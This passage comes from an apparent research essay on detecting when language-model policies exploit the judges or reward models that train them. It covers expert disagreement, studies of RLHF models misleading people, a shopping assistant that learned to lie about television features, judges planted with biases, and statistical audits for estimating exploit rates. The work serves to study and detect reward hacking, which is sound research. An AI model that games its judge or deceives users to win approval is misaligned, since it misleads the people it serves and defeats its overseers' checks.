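The limit would also matter less if judging were much easier than doing the task. That is plausible for checking whether a cited paper exists, but *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judging is often not much easier for questions that need expertise. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers. Six models answered these and another 40 questions on maths and reasoning, and human experts rated each of the 1,200 responses three times. Five of the models then acted as judges.

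The judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. In one test, each judge chose between a correct response and an incorrect one. When GPT-4o used its own answer as a guide, its agreement with the experts (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Giving the judge an answer written by a human expert restored much of the agreement. With such an answer, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

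These models are also several generations old, and current ones would answer more of the questions. But a developer who wants a policy to do research at the edge of what models can do will still give the judge questions it can't answer. She also can't give the judge a correct answer for comparison, because a literature review doesn't have one. Model-written answers are a risky substitute. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 of them wrong or badly reasoned.

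This weakness can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. A policy that gives all the same answers as the judge, mistakes included, gets full marks, while one that corrects some of those mistakes loses a point for each. Dorner and colleagues prove that if several policies correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Failing a good answer isn't an exploit, but a policy trained on these verdicts gets more reward for copying the judge's mistakes than for correcting them.

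### Disagreement among experts

The discussion so far has treated the experts as right, but experts can disagree or be unsure. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, experts wrote the finance questions to have a single correct answer, and the raters could consult a reference answer. Even so, all three raters gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. The comparison with the judges excluded the 14% on which the raters reached no consensus or agreed only that they were unsure. A published agreement figure may therefore leave out the cases where a judge's verdict is hardest to check.

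Experts on writing disagree too, as the earlier figures for fiction and argument quality showed. The evidence for medicine is thinner. *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), a blog post, reports 64% to 68% agreement between model judges and people in specialised fields including dietetics and mental health. Krumdick and colleagues describe a study that compared GPT-4 with professionals in those two fields on 25 questions and found only moderate agreement. None of this evidence justifies treating one doctor's verdict on medical advice as the truth.

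Random mistakes by experts push the measured rate towards one half rather than cancelling out. Suppose each expert gets a random 10% of reports wrong. Of the 180 passed reports, 45 are bad and 135 are good. An expert will call about 40 of the bad ones and 14 of the good ones bad, which makes 54, or 30% instead of 25%. Using the majority verdict of three such experts lowers the figure to about 26%, as long as their mistakes are independent, but takes three times as many ratings.

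A majority vote doesn't help when the instructions are ambiguous. Guerdan and colleagues describe what happens when raters must choose between two verdicts they consider equally acceptable under the instructions. Suppose either verdict would be fair on 100 of the 1,000 reports, and the experts, forced to choose, fail all 100 while the judge passes them all. Those reports add ten percentage points to the gap, even though nobody made a mistake. Letting the experts mark every verdict they consider reasonable would reveal this. If the experts record only forced choices, the developer can't in general work out which other verdicts they considered reasonable.

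The problem also affects the choice of judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity. The usual method, which compares judges with forced ratings, selected a judge that did 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. Rating toxicity is very different from rating literature reviews, so the size of the effect may not be the same. But prediction-powered inference also assumes that each output has one correct rating. If the experts were forced to choose, it gives an unbiased estimate of their forced choices.

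Even careful expert ratings become less useful over time. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, warns that a different group of experts would produce different numbers and that, once the original experts are no longer available, adding a newer model means repeating the whole study. A developer who compares exploit rates measured a year apart can reduce the problem by having the new experts also rate some of the old outputs.

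### Experts who are misled

Expert mistakes that training has encouraged are worse than random ones. If the policy's tricks also fool the experts, the experts will miss some of the 45 bad reports. If they miss nine, the measured rate falls from 25% to 20%, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the error.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether models' answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. They reported that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, often through a reward model that imitates those people.

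The evidence has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A policy can't learn to answer correctly from such examples, so it can earn reward only by being persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the experiments with a newer model and a few small fixes, and the exploitation disappeared. When they also corrected the main bugs, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate.

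The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups, and they explicitly don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. A comment under *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the original set-up as realistic. I think the critics have the stronger argument, since few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer. But a policy can face the same situation by accident, for example when someone asks for a literature review and the policy can't find the papers, which leaves it little to offer except a confident tone.

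*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers weaker support for the original claim. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, and all four measured kinds of misleading language became more common, including unverified claims and statements that are true but deceptive. But the ratings measure satisfaction, and an evaluator may like an answer without being fooled by it.

Experts with time to open the cited papers should be harder to mislead than people with ten minutes. But if careful reading takes four times as long, a budget for 180 ratings pays for only 45, and the margin of error on a 25% rate of bad reports grows from 6 points to 13. The smaller sample is worth it if quick readers would miss thirty of the 45 bad reports among the 180, which would lower the measured rate by about 17 points. It isn't worth it if they would miss only nine, which would lower the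 rate by five points.

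## Delayed real-world outcomes

A report that misleads a careful expert can still fail when somebody acts on it, so a developer can use real outcomes as the reference. She records the judge's score and waits until somebody has carried out the idea or followed the advice, or until the forecast has resolved. Then she compares the score with the result. Suppose a policy writes 200 forecasts with reasons and the judge passes 150 of them. If those 150 turn out no more accurate than the 50 it rejected, the judge was rewarding something other than good forecasting. The developer could not learn this from the judge's verdicts alone or from the label-free reliability statistics that Zhu (2026) examines in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*.

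### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that experts had already scored on paper. The ideas came from an earlier study by the same team, some written by researchers and some by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as maths, factuality and bias, and were supposed to be feasible within three months.

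Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. If participants had chosen freely, they would probably have taken the ideas that looked best. Nineteen people carried out a human idea and 24 carried out a model's. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method, and both groups made about three changes per project. They spent 103 hours on average and delivered their code and a four-page paper. Another 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

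| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, the model's ideas dropped by between one and two points on each measure, while the human ideas dropped only on the overall score. Stricter reviewers in the second round would have marked down both groups, so strictness alone is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear which ideas were better after execution. The human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences is significant when each project's reviews are averaged into one score. Most are significant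 if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but they aren't independent because each project received four or five of them.

Reviewers of a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and some explicitly assumed it would, while reviewers of a finished paper could see the results, the missing baselines and how much computing the method needed. One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another had impressed reviewers by promising ratings from native speakers of several languages. The participant replaced the speakers with a model judge to save money, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved. Participants replaced human raters in this way for six of the model's ideas, but Si and colleagues found the same gap when they excluded those six.

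The early scores also did a poor job of predicting how individual ideas would score after execution. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few projects, the true correlation could still be 0.3 for the model's ideas and 0.5 for the human ones, so these results don't prove that the early scores were worthless.

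The study gives a reason for caution about using expert ratings as a reference, because the experts overrated ideas that they could only read. It doesn't measure exploitation, since the overrating occurred even though nobody had trained the agent on these reviewers' scores. To detect exploitation, a developer would need to repeat the study with the same policy before and after training against a judge, and check whether the drop in scores from idea to finished paper had grown. The reference would still be partly opinion, because reviewers scored the finished papers too.

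Model judges may have similar trouble with untested text. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of research ideas, each pairing an idea that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite of it. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to a search tool did not prevent this. But nobody tested the rewrites, so some of them may have been improvements.

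### Executing ideas automatically

Machines can now carry out some AI research experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns an idea written in plain words into a change to existing code, and a cluster of processors runs the experiment and returns the result. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small model for maths, starting from an accuracy of 48.0%, and to train a small language model to a lower loss, or prediction error, within 25 minutes.

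They first ran a search in which a model saw earlier ideas with their results and proposed variations or new ideas. Within ten rounds the search found a maths recipe with 69.4% accuracy, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. Its best recipe for the language model reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, but the best human solution took 2.1.

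They also tried reinforcement learning with the experimental result as the reward. The average accuracy of the maths ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round did not improve. Failed experiments received no reward, and more elaborate ideas failed more often, so the policy learned to propose simple ones. On the language-model task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 by the end.

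The reward on that task was one divided by the loss, so an idea that matched the baseline loss of 3.255 received a reward of 0.307. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. An increase from 63% to 80% in the share of experiments that ran would explain the whole rise, even if no idea beat the baseline.

Measured results can also have loopholes. During development, several ideas changed the small model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowered the loss without improving the model. Si and colleagues closed that loophole by making the model predict one word at a time in the final check. With this precaution, a developer could use such a system to test a judge of research ideas: the judge would score the ideas first, and the system would then run a random sample of them. For code, hidden tests already provide this kind of outcome within seconds.

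### Trials of advice

Measuring the effects of advice requires giving it to people and following them over time. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 640 small business owners in Kenya either access to a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The owners reported their own results and might have wanted to please the researchers, so it matters that the guide gave the comparison group a reason to feel helped too. The researchers surveyed the owners three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards, and combined revenue and profit into one index.

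The trial found no clear benefit or harm overall (average effect 0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained about 15%. The 2024 working paper suggested that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops that explanation and finds that neither the questions owners asked nor the advice they received accounted for the difference. It seems to have come from which advice they chose to implement.

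This complicates checking a judge against outcomes, because an outcome depends on both the advice and the person who uses it. A judge that reads only the conversations would have had little basis for scoring the two groups' advice differently, and similar scores wouldn't have been wrong about the text.

Trials of personal advice point to a similar gap between good impressions and results. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit, including on effectiveness, but nobody measured what happened to people who followed it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that included this follow-up. Some of its 2,302 UK participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of these later reported following its advice. A model that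 graded the transcripts found that the advice rarely broke safety guidelines. Two to three weeks later, the advice had brought no lasting gain in well-being over casual conversation. The grader may well have been right, since it checked whether the advice was safe, not whether it helped.

None of these trials compares a policy before and after training against a judge, so none measures an exploit rate. A developer could come closer to measuring one by randomly assigning users to the version from before or after training. If the newer version's judge scores are much higher but its users are no better off, exploitation is a plausible explanation.

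### Ratings given in hindsight

In a small experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. A larger language model played the customers during training. Each assistant could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask it which ones met a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

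Liang and colleagues also scored each decision by its true value to the customer. A product without the required feature counted as −1 and no purchase as 0. For a suitable product, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When an assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while true value fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it.

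They then tested both assistants on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, the ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight ratings. Once buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. With the first assistant, 64% regretted the purchase and returned the product, compared with 23% with the second.

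The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is much better evidence of exploitation than the drop in the research study, because the assistant had trained on immediate ratings and a comparable assistant without that incentive showed no drop. But outcomes in this setting were very easy to measure, since each customer had one clear requirement, a table held the right answer, and the result was available in seconds. Advice on whether to pay off a mortgage early can't be checked this way.

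Liang and colleagues propose simulating slower outcomes. A model predicts what will follow from the customer's decision without seeing the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the prediction by making false claims. They argue that this protection holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, which seems too optimistic because the assistant still influences which option the customer chooses. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one kind of investment always does well, the assistant can earn reward by steering customers towards it.

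### Which outputs get an outcome

Developers usually act on the outputs that look best. In the example of 1,000 research reports, acting on the 900 that the judge passed would eventually reveal that 25% of them are bad. Calculating the false-positive rate also requires knowing how many of the reports the judge failed are bad, which is unknown because nobody acted on them. The developer can estimate that number by also acting on a small random sample of the failed reports.

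When a model gives advice, people determine which outputs have outcomes to measure by choosing which advice to follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice from an AI less often when it came with a bad justification. Suppose 700 of 1,000 pieces of advice are good, and people follow 80% of the good advice but only 40% of the bad advice because its justifications sound weak. The developer then observes 560 good outcomes and 120 bad ones, a failure rate of 18%. If training teaches the policy to justify bad advice as convincingly as good advice, people follow 80% of the bad advice too, which produces 240 bad outcomes and raises the failure rate to 30%. More people are harmed even though the model gives no more bad advice than before.

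The usual remedy is to compare everyone who was offered the advice with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they followed it, as Otis and colleagues did in Kenya. This makes the effect harder to detect. If only half of the people offered the advice follow it, the average effect is half as large, and detecting it takes four times as many people.

People also drop out before later outcomes are measured. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied people who use chatbots for company, and 439 of its 1,182 participants answered a second survey about a year after the first. The study applied a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave. If people hurt by the advice are less willing to answer, the outcomes will look too good. In Kenya, 97% of the owners completed all four later surveys, partly because only people who had already completed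 three surveys could join.

### How luck hides quality

Because luck affects every outcome, a developer needs many of them to see a difference in quality. The size of an effect, $d$, is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of outcomes within a group. With $n$ cases per group, luck alone gives that difference a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

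$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.2, conventionally considered small, takes 400 cases per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600. Participants in the ideation–execution study earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or nearly $2,700 per project. At that rate, two groups of 400 projects would cost about $2.1 million before computing costs and take some 40 years of full-time work. Si and colleagues managed with 43 projects because the effect was large and they compared each idea with its own earlier score, which removed much of the variation between ideas.

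Measurements taken before the trial can help in the same way. Otis and colleagues adjusted for the owners' earlier results and pooled several surveys, which gave them about the same precision as a simple comparison with twice as many people.

Effects of advice are often small. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a break-up. Among the 173 people who answered after a month, the difference in distress was 0.26 standard deviations. By the formula, a simple comparison needs about 240 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably. With 173 people in total, it would detect the effect only about 40% of the time. The trial did find a significant effect at one month, but it used a model that also included data from the earlier surveys. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several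 universities, the standardised coefficients for loneliness and belonging were 0.03 and 0.04. These coefficients aren't on the same scale as $d$, but they indicate very small effects.

Exploitation is particularly hard to establish because the developer has to show that outcomes did not improve. Even with 400 cases per group, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so a policy that has only learned to score higher with the judge would be hard to distinguish from one that has also become slightly more useful.

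Investment returns are even noisier. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) note in *ValueBlindBench* that over periods shorter than several years, the noise in returns is about as large as the signal, and that a sound investment case can look wrong for two quarters and prove right over five years. They therefore test the judges before any returns are known. Four models made 1,000 trading decisions from short stretches of cryptocurrency prices and explained each one. Three judges scored the explanations from 1 to 5, along with 100 test cases. Half of the test cases were long, confident and wrong, and the other half were correct but at most 60 words long.

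The models' own explanations averaged 4.35. The confident wrong ones scored 1.44, so the judges were not simply rewarding confidence. The short correct ones scored only 1.54, which is 2.81 points below the models' own. Chang and colleagues attribute this penalty to a threshold at around 60 words, but their other figures don't fit that explanation. Gemini kept 84% of its explanations under 60 words, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5, yet the two models' average scores differed by less than 0.01. Most of the penalty must have come from something else about the short test cases.

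Chang and colleagues did not compare the scores with later prices, and they don't claim to measure investment skill. Tests like theirs can expose a judge's faults years before investment returns are known, but they can't show whether the explanations the judge prefers lead to profitable investments.

### Outcomes that arrive too late or reward the wrong thing

By the time an outcome is known, the developer may have replaced the model. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot that ran in May and June 2024, but the paper did not appear until November 2025. The researchers also had to retrain part of the chatbot during the trial, so the results may not reflect any single version. Outcomes for an old policy still show how well the judge assessed that policy's outputs, but like old expert ratings, they are not a reliable guide to the judge's errors on the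 next policy.

Some outcomes arrive quickly but are easy to influence. A research paper may collect citations because its topic is fashionable or because it overstates its results. A headline that withholds the main point gets clicks. The customers in Liang and colleagues' experiment approved of an assistant that lied to them. A developer who uses these outcomes only for measurement gets a biased reference. If she also trains on them, the policy will learn to produce whatever raises citations, clicks or approval.

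### Early proxies for late outcomes

Developers can avoid some of the delay by using an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. Medical researchers do this when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. In their automated experiments, Si and colleagues likewise rewarded each idea based on its loss after 25 minutes of training, and measured the time to reach the target loss only for the best idea. They acknowledge that ideas that work on the small models they used may not work on larger ones.

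A correlation between the proxy and the outcome isn't enough. To compare two policies by a proxy $S$ instead of a late outcome $Y$, the developer needs the same proxy value to predict the same outcome under both:

$$P(Y \mid S, \text{old policy}) = P(Y \mid S, \text{new policy})$$

Suppose that before training, a policy writes 100 research ideas and 30 of them pass a small experiment. Later, 15 of those 30 work at full scale, as do 7 of the 70 that failed the experiment, for a total of 22. After training, 60 of the policy's 100 new ideas pass the small experiment. At the old rates, 30 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40 should work at full scale, so the developer expects 34 successes. But if the policy has learned tricks that only help in small experiments, perhaps a quarter of the 60 will work. The total would then be 19, which is lower than before training even though the pass rate on the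 small experiment, the proxy, doubled.

Exploiting a proxy means raising it in ways that don't raise the outcome, which violates the condition for relying on it. A proxy that worked well for years can therefore fail once a developer trains against it. The only direct check is to run a random sample of the new policy's ideas at full scale, including both those that pass the proxy test and those that fail it.

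The same caution applies to the ideation–execution study, where Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past research to predict whether a new idea will work, and using the predictions as a reward. Such a model would have the advantage of learning from outcomes rather than impressions. But it would still score an idea from its text, so a policy could learn to write ideas that resemble past successes.

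An early outcome can also mislead without any exploitation. In the break-up trial, the chatbot's advantage was smaller after a month than after a week. Between those two points, people without the chatbot improved more than people with it, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why writing has hardly any outcomes

Some writing has a practical purpose, so a developer can check whether it worked. For example, the developer can count the donations a fundraising letter brings in, or see whether readers can assemble a shelf from a set of instructions. A short story has no such test, because it exists to affect its readers, and their impression of it is the result. Sales and clicks are poor measures of that impression, since sales depend on the cover, the publicity and the author's name, and clicks depend mostly on the title.

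Waiting a month before asking a reader about a story helps a little, because she can then say whether she still remembers it or wants to read it again, and a trick that charmed her at first may no longer work. But she learns no new fact that could correct her first impression, unlike a buyer who discovers that a television doesn't have 8K resolution.

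## Adversarial audits of high-scoring outputs

A developer can ask someone to look for exploits directly, even when no outcome will ever settle whether an output is good. In an *adversarial audit*, the reader suspects that an output has fooled the judge and tries to work out how. She might check whether the cited papers support the claims, or delete the paragraph that calls the report rigorous and have the judge score the rest. Unlike an expert rating of whether the report is good, an audit can identify a specific, nameable exploit, which the developer can then count, as OpenAI did with the goblins in its models' outputs.

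Auditors usually start with the highest-scoring outputs, because exploits raise the score and training reinforces outputs that score high. But in training methods that compare each answer with a group of others to the same prompt, an answer's lead over the group matters more than its score. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this effect for groups of 16 answers that either pass or fail. If only one answer passes, it gets an advantage of 3.75, while if eight pass, each gets 0.97. An auditor who wants to know what the policy is about to learn should therefore look first at answers that passed when most of their group failed.

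In experiments on coding tasks, Li and colleagues penalised every exploit that an audit caught. Exploitation fell to nearly zero when they audited the groups with the fewest passes first. When they audited groups in random order under the same budget rule, 36% to 52% of the answers late in training were still exploits.

Audits that concentrate on suspicious cases don't give an overall rate. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two model judges to decide whether an agent had cheated. The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. People then checked 31 mostly difficult runs, especially ones where the judges disagreed. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 clear cases, or 76%. The researchers don't treat this as an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy, which could be much higher on ordinary runs.

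### From an audited sample to an overall rate

Suppose a policy generates 10,000 outputs. Auditors read 100 drawn at random from the 1,000 with the highest scores and find 30 that exploit the judge. They read another 100 drawn at random from the other 9,000 and find 2. The 30% rate applies only to the top-scoring tenth. Pooling the two samples gives 32 exploits in 200 outputs, or 16%, but this figure depends on how many outputs the auditors read from each group.

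The auditors read one in ten of the top outputs, so each exploit they found there stands for 10. They read one in 90 of the rest, so each exploit found there stands for 90. The estimate is

$$30 \times 10 + 2 \times 90 = 480$$

exploits, or 4.8% of all outputs. Horvitz and Thompson published the general rule in 1952. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that the auditors would read output $i$, then the estimated number of exploits is

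$$\hat{E} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{exploits found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Every output needs some chance of being audited. If the auditors had read only the top-scoring outputs, they could not have learned about the other 9,000, however they weighted the results.

The 95% margin on the 4.8% is roughly ±2.6 points, and most of it comes from the lower group. If the auditors had found one exploit there instead of two, the estimate would have been 390 exploits, and with three it would have been 570. A simple random sample of 200 outputs would have had an only slightly worse margin, about ±3.0 points, but it would have turned up about ten exploits instead of 32. Starting with the highest-scoring outputs therefore helps mainly by giving the auditors more exploits to study.

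The weights can also cause trouble when a developer uses audits to correct the reward during training. In one of their two coding environments, Li and colleagues audited a random 28% of the passing answers. To make up for the exploits they missed, they gave each one they caught a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8, which kept the average reward the same as if they had audited every answer. This reduced exploitation, but the trained policies solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than policies trained with the targeted audits. Li and colleagues attribute this loss partly to the randomness of the correction. A developer can therefore reasonably use targeted audits for training, as long as she doesn't publish the raw exploitation rate from those audits as an estimate for all outputs.

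### Exploits that the auditors miss

The estimate of 480 includes only exploits that the auditors would recognise if they read every output. To estimate how many they would miss, the developer can mix unmarked outputs containing *planted exploits* into the ones they audit. The share of planted exploits that the auditors find is their *detection recall*. If they find 60%, the corrected estimate is 480/0.6 = 800, and the overall rate rises from 4.8% to 8%.

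This correction is also uncertain. If the 60% came from finding 30 of 50 planted exploits, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which would put the corrected rate between 6.5% and 10.3%. The small number of audited outputs would widen that range further.

The correction also assumes that everything the auditors flag is a real exploit. Suppose they also flag 2% of clean outputs by mistake. The formula that corrects a judge's pass rate for its errors works here too:

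$$\frac{0.048 - 0.02}{0.60 - 0.02} = 0.048$$

The corrected rate is 4.8% again, because the false flags happen to cancel out the missed exploits. The developer therefore has to mix in outputs that she knows are clean, and it can be hard to be sure that they are. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a model auditor on reports and datasets with deliberate faults, alongside supposedly clean ones. Dong read the auditor's objections to the supposedly clean items and found that some pointed to real defects introduced by accident.

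Recall also depends on how many times the auditor reads each program and what instructions it gets. Dong tested a model auditor on programs known to be faulty or correct. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings together caught 30%, but they also flagged 16% of the correct programs. In another test, the auditor flagged 10 of 56 faulty programs with the original instructions and 25 with an added sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. A developer who changes the auditor's instructions therefore can't assume that recall will stay the same.

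The number of planted exploits in each output can also affect measured recall. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on code files with different numbers of security flaws. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the flaws in files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. If auditors of reports behave similarly, planting several exploits in each test report would make their recall look too low, and dividing by it would make the estimated exploit rate too high. Dividing the 4.8% by a recall of 91% gives 5.3%, while dividing it by 39% gives 12.3%.

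### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the auditors had found no exploits in their 100 outputs from the lower group. The weighted estimate for that group would be zero, but a sample of 100 can easily miss something rare. If a share $p$ of the outputs are exploits, the chance of finding none in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

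$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 100 clean outputs, the limit is about 3%, or 270 of the 9,000, which is nearly as many exploits as the audit found evidence of in the whole top group. If the auditors recognise only 60% of exploits, the limit rises to 5%, or 450 outputs.

To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditors would have to check 3,000 outputs without finding anything. This takes little time if a program can search for the exploit, but a very long time if a person has to verify every citation.

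### Estimating missed exploits from two auditors

A developer without planted exploits can have two auditors read the same outputs separately and compare their lists. Ecologists count fish in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose auditor A finds 30 exploits, auditor B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, which suggests that B finds 60% of exploits. If so, B's 24 exploits imply a total of 24/0.6, or 40. In general, the estimate is

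$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers that each auditor found and $m$ is the number that both found. The two lists contain 36 different exploits, so about four remain unfound.

This assumes that the auditors are independent, so that B is no more likely to find an exploit that A found than one that A missed. Suppose the outputs contain 60 exploits. Forty are easy to see, and the other 20 are invented sources that neither auditor looks up. If A finds 75% of the easy ones and B finds 60%, they will have 30 and 24 exploits on their lists and about 18 in common. The estimate will be about 40, because neither list includes any of the invented sources. If instead one auditor checks facts and the other looks at style, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will overstate how many exploits they missed.

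Auditors' lists can overlap too much even if the auditors never confer. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes 24 software audits by models, which found 51 distinct defects that weren't yet public. Fifteen turned up in only one audit, while 14 turned up in at least half. When some defects are much easier to find than others, two auditors will both find the easy ones, and the estimate will be too low. Shared instructions also increase overlap. Three audits by an open model without guidance had no unpublished defect in common, whereas with full guidance all three found the same 10 out of 25. A shared checklist therefore makes the auditors look more thorough, even if it omits a whole kind of exploit.

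Two sessions of the same model are particularly doubtful as independent checks. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) used separate sessions of one model to audit its analysis, acknowledged that they might overlook the same violations, and then repeated two main analyses with a model from a different family.

Confirming that two auditors make different mistakes takes a lot of data. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes measuring how often a doctor and a medical model get the same case wrong. In its example, a doctor and a model with truly independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few developers could audit that many literature reviews, so they will usually have to assume independence.

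### A judge with a known bias

People usually write planted outputs themselves, so these may miss the ways a trained policy would fool the judge. Wang and colleagues instead planted a bias in the judge and let training produce the exploits. In CHERRL, the test environment they used for the runs with favoured words and self-praise, a model scores each answer against a rubric. The same model, with different instructions, checks for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the score if it is present. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can see both parts.

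The experiments tested each of four features on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one, giving eight settings with one bias each. The features were certain words, polite closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model.

Wang and colleagues judged that exploitation had begun when two conditions held at the same step. The average gap between the total score and the score without the bonus had to be large enough, and they tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. Since the bonus is always 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers received it. The feature also had to appear in enough of the answers that scored at least 0.99, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. The 12 combinations of thresholds gave 12 estimates of the onset, some identical. They used the most common estimate as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends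 of an interval around it.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It didn't learn to use polite phrases on the instruction-following data or the fixed format on the medical data. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those two settings for the policy to discover them in time.

The policy that learned self-praise on the medical data saw its score on a medical benchmark fall from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. But the score without the bonus comes from a model judge with its own biases, so CHERRL shows when a policy exploits the added bias but not whether it is also exploiting another one.

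Five of the researchers also read 120 answers from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs, without knowing which were which. They graded the planted feature as absent, weak or dominant, and all five agreed on 85 of the answers. This suggests that people can see these exploits reliably when they are told which feature to look for, as Wang and colleagues had told these readers. An auditor of an ordinary training run doesn't have that information.

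### Finding the onset from training logs

Their detection agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing text, had a more realistic task. It received the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from each training run, but no information about the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, picked a feature that had become more common, and counted how often that feature appeared at steps in between. It then looked more closely at the steps where the feature started to spread.

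| Dataset and planted bias | Reference onset | Interval | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, polite phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

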